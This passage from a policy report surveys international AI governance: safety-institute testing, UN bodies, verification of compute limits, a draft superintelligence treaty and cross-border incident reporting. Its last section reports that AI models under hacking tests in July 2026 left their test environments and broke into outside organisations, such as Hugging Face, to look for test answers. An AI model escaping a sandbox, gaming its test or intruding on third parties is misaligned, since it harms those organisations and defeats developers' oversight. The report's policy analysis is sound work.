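An AI body could use the same method by listing the developers or models that pose the greatest international risk. Each national regulator could then impose stricter testing and security on those within its reach. This would divide the work sensibly, because the international body would need expertise but no power to punish. But the financial board includes both the United States and China. A technology board without them could list American and Chinese developers, but the regulators best placed to supervise those developers would have no duty to respond.

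### The network of AI institutes

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the Paris declaration shortens to NAAIMES. The new name describes the work better, because the network's members compare ways of testing AI and run tests together. They don't license models or decide whether a company has broken the law.

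The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, a pilot, in 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it was given. Because the model was open-weight, each institute could run its own copy without negotiating access.

A larger exercise tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm, such as help with violent crime and leaks of private information. They used AI models to grade the answers and found that humans still needed to check the grades. Safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and were particularly weak against jailbreaks. A country that accepts a foreign institute's English-language results could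 therefore overestimate how safe the model is for its own people.

In mid-2025 the institutes moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. They tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The main lessons were about testing methods. An agent's score can depend on how many attempts and how much computation it is allowed, so two competent institutes can get different results for the same agent. For example, an agent that succeeds at a hacking task 20% of the time will usually fail if it gets one attempt, but has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Regulators who want to accept one another's results must first agree on settings like these.

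These exercises are useful preparation, but they don't yet show that the network can judge a dangerous new model before its release. Judging one would take early access to a closed model, staff with security clearance and a rule for what happens after a bad result. The network's members have very different resources, and China, whose developers make the best open-weight models, was not among the founders. Chinese institutions could still take part in a narrow exercise on an open-weight model, because nobody would have to hand over secret weights.

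### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, without telling governments what policies to adopt. Governments and other groups can discuss that evidence at the Dialogue. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

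The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The wide margin gives the panel broad legitimacy, and poor countries with no AI institute can use its reports without buying access to research. But the United States' opposition matters most, because it hosts most of the frontier developers, and the panel can't compel those companies to give it information.

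It was also slow to start. Governments first agreed to create the two bodies in September 2024, 22 months before the date set for the first Dialogue. At the fivefold yearly growth mentioned earlier, the compute used to train frontier models would grow about nineteenfold in that time. A yearly report can help governments agree on definitions and on which dangers have good evidence, but it will arrive too late to inform decisions about a particular model.

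The Security Council met to discuss AI on September 23, 2026, but it is still unlikely to impose binding duties on frontier developers because the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

### The Council of Europe convention

A government that wants a binding treaty on AI can join the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members and is separate from the EU. Non-European countries helped negotiate the convention and may join it. The United States signed under President Biden, and Canada and Japan signed in 2025.

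The convention requires members to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life. Members must assess risks, give people a way to complain and set up an effective oversight mechanism. The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each member chooses whether to apply the same duties to other private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice.

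Three exemptions make the convention a poor instrument for AI security:

- Members don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security.
- National defence is outside its scope.
- It generally doesn't cover research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The most serious exemption for frontier models is the one for research. A developer may train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before release, and thieves can steal it during that time. The convention might cover some of these cases through the exception for harmful testing, but it doesn't set a compute threshold or a standard for securing weights.

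The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By mid-2025, well over a dozen had signed and none had ratified. A signature obliges a state not to undermine the treaty, but the detailed duties begin only once the treaty is in force for that state. The convention is worth joining for its protection of human rights, and its members could later negotiate a protocol on frontier models. The American signature wouldn't make such a protocol much easier to negotiate, because the present administration opposes international rules.

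### Washington's objection and Beijing's preference

The US administration objects to global regulation in principle, as well as to particular rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. In its view, regulation would slow American companies, whose lead keeps everyone safer. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

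The point about international bureaucracies has some merit, since a body with 193 members could take years to approve a test that engineers need to change every month. But the United States already regulates AI far beyond its borders. Days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, his government imposed new licensing requirements on data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips there. The administration evidently accepts rules that apply abroad when it makes them itself. Other countries could reply that they would be more willing to help enforce American controls if they had some influence over them, for example through an agreed definition of a dangerous model.

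Beijing prefers inclusive bodies. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance and that China would also keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Asked about the American supply-chain agreement with nine countries, the ministry's spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed drawing lines by ideology or forming "closed, exclusive small circles" (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

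Countries outside the American alliance system have good reason to like this position, because they bear part of the risk and the NPT shows how resentful states can become when a few powers write rules that mainly bind others. The best reply is that an inclusive meeting can still produce an agreement that places no obligations on powerful states. China could strengthen its case by inviting institutes from several regions to test a leading Chinese model before its weights become public. Small groups also often start useful work that others can join later. The Paris group, for example, has left its declaration open for others to join.

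### Acting without Washington, and the call for pacing

Middle powers argue that waiting for the United States means accepting risks they had no part in creating. They lack frontier developers but have other sources of influence. Britain has one of the most experienced AI institutes, the Netherlands has ASML, and Japan and the EU are large markets. If they agree on test methods and incident reports now, the United States may later find it easier to join a working system than to build another.

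Nichols (2026) points out in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that nobody knows how signatories will enforce the Paris commitments or how much they can achieve without the two leading AI powers. This objection is close to decisive against a limit on frontier training, but much weaker against securing hospitals, training evaluators or sharing warnings, which help the countries that do them even if the United States never joins. Middle powers are therefore right to act alone on defence and preparation, provided they don't present this as control over frontier AI.

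Staff at AI companies went further in 2026 and called for internationally coordinated pacing, meaning an agreement on how fast frontier development should proceed. Their warning is harder to dismiss than a rival's because they see the competition from inside and many of them would lose money if it slowed. Coordination matters because a company or country that slows down alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

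The best objection to the staff's argument is that a slower pace favours whoever is ahead when it begins. China has much less computing power, so it could see an agreed pace as a way to keep it behind. American officials would worry that China was continuing in secret, and employees in San Francisco or London can't tell either government what a laboratory in Hangzhou is doing. These are reasons to negotiate the terms carefully, but they don't refute the staff's basic argument. Any such deal would depend on the United States and China. Both can attend the UN Dialogue, but it only discusses evidence once a year, so their own talks are a more likely place to negotiate it. The Paris group could prepare by working out what a developer should do during a pause and which test results would justify one.

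### When overlapping bodies help

Scholars call a set of overlapping international bodies with no clear hierarchy a "regime complex". Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, in a study of the rules on plant genetic resources such as seeds. Farming, biodiversity and trade agreements all covered these resources, and none ranked above the others. Governments favored the forum that suited their aims, a practice known as forum shopping. Those that wanted strong patents preferred the trade system, while those that wanted control over their native plants preferred the biodiversity convention.

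AI already has a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions. It includes the bodies described here, the American-led Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and some countries belong to several groups. Overlap helps when each body has a task that the others do poorly. The UN panel could define a serious loss of control, the institutes could write a test for it, and the Paris governments could make their developers run the test. Overlap also allows some work to continue when one body stalls. If a tariff dispute stopped the US–China dialogue, the institutes could keep comparing methods.

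It is dangerous to let states or companies choose between two bodies that do the same task to different standards. Suppose one body requires developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons, at a cost of $5 million, while another accepts a $200,000 review of documents. If either certificate gives access to the same market, most companies will choose the cheaper one, and the stricter body will be under pressure to relax its standard to keep its customers. The importing government can prevent this by accepting only the stricter certificate or by requiring both the test and the review.

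Governments can allow many forums without allowing a free choice among standards. A domestic law can provide that the strictest applicable duty prevails and that joining another organisation never reduces an existing duty. The law should also name the body whose tests count for each purpose. The same approach works for incident reports, with one common form sent to several bodies. This takes less work than filling in several forms and gives companies fewer opportunities to hide a problem in the gaps between them.

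### A choice for one middle-sized country

A hypothetical country has 15 million people, one AI developer about a year behind the frontier, and several large data centres. Its banks and hospitals mostly use American models, but China is its largest trading partner. It has no law on frontier AI. Its new AI institute employs 12 evaluators and wants to examine 24 foreign and domestic models a year.

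A thorough evaluation takes four people three months, or 12 person-months. If the evaluators spend two-thirds of their time on testing, they have 96 person-months a year, enough to test eight of the 24 models. If six institutes of the same size divided the work and accepted one another's results, they could do 48 evaluations a year, enough to test every model twice. The country should therefore seek to work with the institute network first, because no other route would save it so much scarce expertise. It would need a law that lets its institute exchange confidential results, and evaluators skilled enough that the other institutes want its help.

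The country should sign the Paris call next and introduce a short domestic law at the same time. The law would name a national authority, require the country's developer to follow its testing and security standards, and require data centres to report very large training runs. Without this law, the promise to follow national standards would be empty. The country would gain little by waiting for a universal treaty, since a developer a year behind the frontier can still lose model weights that are useful to criminals.

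The government should assign fewer people to the UN, perhaps one diplomat and one scientist. They could use the Dialogue to find other countries with the same needs and push for common definitions. The government could also join the Council of Europe convention if it is willing to meet the human rights duties, but it should not count this as its AI security policy.

The country can't join the US–China talks, and siding with either power would mean giving up a lot. The United States might offer early access to models on the condition that the country share nothing with China. The government could accept that condition for the secret details of a test, while keeping its right to restrict a dangerous model and warn anyone in immediate danger. If China offered cheap computing power in return for leaving the Paris group, the country should refuse, because it would lose partners that test models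 for it in exchange for hardware it could probably rent elsewhere.

Different facts would change this order. A country that made essential chipmaking equipment should start with the other suppliers, since its export licences would give it more influence than its evaluators would. A country with no AI institute might begin with the UN and a larger neighbour's test results. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a real limit on frontier training, even the country in the example should assign some of its evaluators to help verify compliance, because the agreement would protect its people more than anything it could do at home.

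## Checking that other countries keep their commitments

A limit on frontier training would depend heavily on verification, which means gathering and checking evidence that a party is keeping a commitment. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries can manage without trust if each has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also think verification could make more cooperation between the two countries possible.

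### From a rule to a response

Verification has five steps:

1. **State the rule precisely.** Inspectors can't check a promise not to build dangerous models. They can check a promise to train no model with more than 10²⁵ operations, although a model below that limit may still be dangerous.
2. **Declare facilities and activities.** Companies tell their national authority which large data centres they own and what they use them for. Baker and colleagues would include model weights, data and code in the declarations, so inspectors need ways to check these without seeing them.
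3. **Collect evidence.** Inspectors have four questions to answer. Did the company really do the computing it declared? Did that work obey the rule? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does anyone have undeclared chips?
4. **Resolve anomalies.** Inspectors ask for an explanation first. If it doesn't satisfy them, they can investigate one site closely, request more intrusive access or, in an emergency, demand that a data centre shut down while they look.
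5. **Decide on a response.** Governments usually do this themselves. They can suspend their own compliance, withhold chips or impose sanctions.

A country that wants to cheat and knows how well each check works will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to find. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the country will hide a data centre, and the chance of catching it is about 30%. Improving the checks on declarations from 90% to 99% would barely help.

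### Using evidence from domestic regulators

National authorities can collect most of the evidence, but a foreign government may suspect them of helping companies cheat, so it needs some way to check their work.

Foreign inspectors can check an authority's report by inspecting a small random sample of servers. Suppose the authority reports 1,000 servers in a data centre, but 50 are elsewhere. Inspectors who choose 60 from the list at random and ask to see them have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. They must choose the servers themselves, at short notice. They can also compare the list with the chip manufacturer's sales records, which the authority doesn't control.

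For digital records, a company can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The authority could send hashes of training records abroad every week while the records stay in the country. If a dispute arose a year later, inspectors could use the hashes to check whether anyone had changed the records. A hash can't show that a record was true when the company made it, so inspectors would still have to repeat parts of the training.

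Reporting duties also help establish who is responsible for a violation. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a large violation by a company before other countries do. If it reports the violation promptly, the company probably acted alone, whereas a failure to report it suggests that the provider or government was involved.

Governments also have to choose who checks compliance. Baker and colleagues expect countries to trust a neutral body more than a rival's inspectors, but such a body takes longer to set up and has no intelligence service of its own. One compromise is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews, which would give middle powers a useful role.

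### Counting computation

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of that speed (40% utilisation). Together they perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²³ over the 86,400 seconds in a day.

| Chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ |
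|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Monthly inspections could interrupt a 10²⁶ FLOP training run at a data centre with 10,000 chips, but one with 100,000 chips could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run between two visits. Inspectors would need to monitor the larger data centre continuously or have records they could check afterwards.

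Inspectors can use the same arithmetic to detect undeclared work. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the company declares only 2.5 × 10²⁵, the missing 0.6 × 10²⁵ is equal to about 18 days of computing, and the company may have hidden a training run. But utilisation could easily have been 32%, which would explain the whole gap, so inspectors should ask the company about it before making an accusation.

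Even a perfect count of operations would miss several things:

- **Better algorithms.** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, so the 10,000 chips would need three days instead of 29.
- **Distributed work.** Developers can split training between providers or countries, so that no single provider sees all of it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier.
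- **Work after training.** Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is under seven hours on the 10,000 chips. A limit on training also ignores how long the model reasons when someone uses it.

Compute is therefore a good guide to where inspectors should look, but they also need to test what the models can do.

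### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate methods for checking large-scale AI work, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for months. They call these methods "layers" because inspectors could in principle use any one of them to answer all four of their questions, and each would back up the others.

| Layer | What it could show | Access needed | Readiness | Protection of secrets |
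|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data produced a model, and how it scored on tests | Control over the chips' basic software, and perhaps new chips | Early versions exist but are probably hackable | Tests run on protected data and only the result leaves |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Devices inside data centres; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Needs research | Both sides vet the devices and limit what they transmit |
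| Analog sensors | Whether power use and other physical signs fit the declared work | Sensors in data centres, plus a separate secure cluster | Needs research | Both sides guard the cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Regular private contact with staff | Could start soon | Staff report privately, on agreed topics |
| Interviews | Contradictions in the official account | Permission to question staff | Could start soon | Questions stay within an agreed scope |
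| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | No cooperation needed | Already in use | Very little |

Security features in AI chips offer the most direct way to check how another country trains its models. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data it used to train a model. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic using early versions of this technology. But the certificate comes from the chip being checked, and a rival country may have designed or made that chip. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

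Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices that engineers can design for security and add to existing data centres. With sensors, inspectors would also repeat random parts of the declared training on a secure cluster to see whether they got the same result. The inspecting country would supply and protect the machines, and the country under inspection would control what information left the building.

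However, sensors are imprecise. If they can't detect a 5% discrepancy in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 5,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ undeclared operations in 58 days. Work on network taps has advanced since Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. This would supply raw evidence about declared clusters but would not find hidden ones.

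The layers that depend on people need little new technology, and frontier projects have involved many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is 95%. With 20 people, it is only 18%. I expect this protection to weaken, because a government could choose a small, loyal team and AI is taking over more of the work that engineers once did.

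Using several layers of verification helps most when they fail for different reasons. A small, loyal team would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so combining the two gains fairly little. Baker and colleagues are optimistic that all six layers could eventually work, but they expect determined states to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Funders had granted only $4.1 million in 2024 for one of the leading hardware designs.

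### Which hardware suits which agreement

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are and how well they suit different kinds of regulation:

| Who is checking | Best-suited mechanisms | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulator | Cloud providers' usage records; customer identity checks; software that recognises AI training; proof from secure chips; licences for large training runs | Mostly available now or soon |
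| Partner in a bilateral deal | Checks on chips' location; proof of authorisation that chips must renew; export controls; controls on chipmaking equipment; remote disabling | Mixed |
| Treaty body | Meters inside chips; cryptographic proof of training; tamper-resistant monitoring processors; off-switches; supply-chain controls; physical inspection | Mostly needs research, but inspection is available now |

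As with Ansari's controls on running models, a domestic regulator can rely on its legal power over companies, while a foreign government needs evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' honesty. A treaty body needs evidence that rival governments will all accept, which is even harder to get.

Location checks are a good example of evidence that could support a bilateral deal. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 km of the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost under $1 million over several years. It would locate chips but wouldn't show what they are doing.

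Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work began in 2026, they would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects chip production to stay concentrated enough for such mechanisms to be imposed until between 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, and the ratings are one author's reading of published work. Still, a treaty signed in the next few years would have to rely mainly on inspectors, records and staff.

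Ansari thinks the hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering costs a company more than compliance and leaves traces when a government does it, since even a capable state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. Remote disabling has a political problem that better engineering can't solve. Few countries will buy chips that a foreign government can switch off, unless several governments have to approve each shutdown.

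### Finding hidden data centres

Most of these mechanisms only work on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on supervising known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing that matters shrinks.

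Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless someone is hiding them. Below that size, sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. That threshold comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. By the calculation above, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations but only 29 days to reach 10²⁴. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

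Ownership records narrow the search for hidden chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop hidden stocks from growing, and those stocks would gradually become outdated. This seems a better use of effort than searching every building, because so few companies make the chips.

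### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a threat to human survival. Their 2025 draft agreement would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Its main limits are:

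| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Training a new model with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping computing power above 16 H100s together | Only in monitored facilities |

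These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so developers would not be allowed to train a similar model today. Three other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The limit on chips would affect anyone with about $500,000 of equipment at 2025 prices. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴.

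The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially make up its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access. Members would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. To check compliance with the ban, they would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills, and protect whistleblowers.

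Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a violator, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting its project. Any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so members would not have to prove intent.

Scher and colleagues justify such a strict regime by the size of the possible loss. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that nobody can say in advance how much training is dangerous, so a limit must leave a wide margin. It must also cover every country, because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into a pause by the United States alone. They include the research ban because efficiency triples each year, which would otherwise let developers reach the same capabilities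 under any fixed cap. Most of these measures follow fairly directly if one accepts their estimate of the risk.

The most obvious difficulty is feasibility. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist. Their limit of 10²⁴ operations is also in the range where hidden sites are hardest to find, and research can be done with much less equipment than training. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. Counting chips avoids much of this problem, which is one reason the draft relies on computing limits.

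The draft would also concentrate power, because two governments would decide who may train models and officials everywhere would monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reason to worry about the race, but the coalition could still be dangerous. The safeguards they suggest, such as narrow powers and shared control, would need to be in the treaty from the start.

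The lost benefits are harder to estimate. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But the world would give up whatever stronger general models might contribute to medicine and science, perhaps for decades. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million could reasonably decide that reducing it isn't worth losing those benefits.

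The draft is also becoming outdated. According to the draft, the plan would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it in 2025, but models that were already dangerous when run would require controls on running them too. A training cap can't recall the open-weight models that already help attackers break into software. The staged version of the plan is more useful for now because it begins with transparency and confidence-building between governments, which would also help with much milder agreements.

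### Missed violations and false accusations

Inspectors can make two kinds of mistake, and reducing one usually increases the other. If they miss a violation, a dangerous project continues and the countries that complied fall behind. If they accuse an innocent country, they may halt useful work, expose secrets during the investigation and give that country a reason to leave the agreement.

If most countries comply, many alarms will be false. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a country is cheating, and a test catches 90% of violations but raises an alarm in 5% of innocent cases. After one alarm, the chance that the country is cheating is only 27%. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 87%.

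The right response depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a missed violation does 100 units of harm, a mistaken pause at a data centre does 10, and mistaken sanctions do 200. Assume for simplicity that either response would end a real violation. A pause is better than doing nothing if the chance of cheating is above 9%, while sanctions are better than doing nothing only if it is above 67%. One alarm would justify the pause but not the sanctions. A second alarm would justify sanctions if the country refused to pause.

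The amount of evidence needed to act would differ for each rule. Missing a late declaration would do little harm, so inspectors can wait for good evidence. Quite weak evidence of a secret training run that might produce an uncontrollable system could justify a pause, because nobody could undo the harm. The agreement should set these standards in advance, when no country knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. It should also create a permanent commission of experts where countries can explain anomalies privately, which arms control researchers consider especially valuable. Repeated ambiguous cases might still deserve a partial penalty, since otherwise a country could commit a serious violation through many small ones.

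## Reporting and handling AI incidents across borders

A country can keep all its commitments and still have an accident that harms another. Governments therefore need a quick way to warn one another as well as a way to check compliance. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being tested had entered the systems of outside organisations. European and American rules set deadlines for companies to report some such incidents to their regulators, but they don't require the regulators to warn foreign governments.

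### The July 2026 intrusions

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software bugs, and had removed its usual safeguards for the test. Over the weekend of July 11, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI took ten days from the intrusion to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI publicly identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

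OpenAI later found that the models had reached more organisations than it first reported, according to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Other AI executives demanded more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report after its review (Fortune, 2026).

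Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own tests on July 23 and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude had entered an outside organisation's systems. It tried to notify the organisations on July 27 but reached only two of them. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three had not noticed the intrusion.

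An AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the intrusions between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. If the first happened in April, at least 12 weeks passed before Anthropic identified it. A duty to review test transcripts promptly might have shortened that delay, but a stricter reporting deadline would not have, because reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident.

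In the United States, state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. In September it was still unclear whether the federal government was investigating, according to the Center for American Progress. Both companies paused training new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

### Europe's inquiry and the research exemption

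*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. They had already given documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asks developers, among other things, whether their models can break out of the environments they run in.

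The Commission also wants to know whether the intrusions affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters reads the exemption as covering tests before release, and connects the duty to report serious incidents with market access. Bloomberg's sources think the intrusions could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues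 that the exemption ends once a model is deployed, even inside the company.

The exemption depends on timing, so it may cover some models and not others. The case for it looks strong for OpenAI's unreleased model, unless the company was already using that model internally for other work. The case looks much weaker for any model already on sale in the EU at the time of the test. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as a planned test outside the laboratory, which fits an accidental escape poorly.

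The companies may have a second defence because the intrusions happened before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, although those duties already applied. Legislators could settle the main question for future cases by ending the exemption as soon as a test affects someone else's system.

### Who must report, and how soon

The reporting deadlines come from three texts: the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The EU code is voluntary and specifies deadlines for the AI Act's binding duty to report without undue delay.

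| Step | What counts | Deadline | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to the EU's AI Office | "Serious incidents", including cyber breaches that injure nobody | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Company to California's Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days | Exempt from public records requests |
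| Company to a new office in New York's financial regulator | The same four kinds | 72 hours | Exempt, even after the office passes a report to another government body |
| Company to police or another suitable authority, in both states | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Depends on the authority |
| Regulator to a foreign government | Not defined | **No duty** | Depends on each law's sharing rules |
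| Company or regulator to the affected organisation | Not defined | **No duty in these texts** | Not defined |

The two states' four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- access to or theft of model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the laws define it;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

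If the July intrusions injured nobody and caused less than the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe, only the last of these, which involves deception, could apply. A model can leave its test environment without deceiving anyone, so California may have had no right to a report. The rule on stolen weights is even harder to defend. In both states, a company whose frontier model is stolen need not report the theft until someone is hurt, and by then the thieves may have made many copies. The EU code requires a report within five days of the company learning of the theft.

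The laws' reporting deadlines also start at different times. New York's 72 hours begin once a company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't postpone the report by prolonging its investigation. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the period started. But New York's law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no such limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

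Companies must report the most information under the EU code. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, what the company has done and what it thinks officials should do. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### One intrusion on a single timeline

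In a hypothetical case set in March 2027, with New York's law in force, an American developer tests an agent in California. The developer has signed the EU code, sells the model in Europe and is subject to both state laws. The agent escapes and enters the system of a Dutch company that manages hospital equipment. This disrupts a patient's treatment and causes a serious injury. The developer discovers all of this on day 10.

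| Day | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, because the developer doesn't know | Nobody |
| 11 | California and New York, if patients are still in imminent danger | A suitable authority |
| 12 | EU code, if the intrusion also caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure | AI Office |
| 13 | New York | State regulator |
| 15 | EU code, for a serious cyber breach | AI Office |
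| 20 | EU code, if the patient dies and the developer learned of this on day 10 | AI Office |
| 25 | California; EU code, for serious harm to health | State emergency office; AI Office |
| 43 | EU code, first update if the case is unresolved and the first report arrived on day 15 | AI Office |
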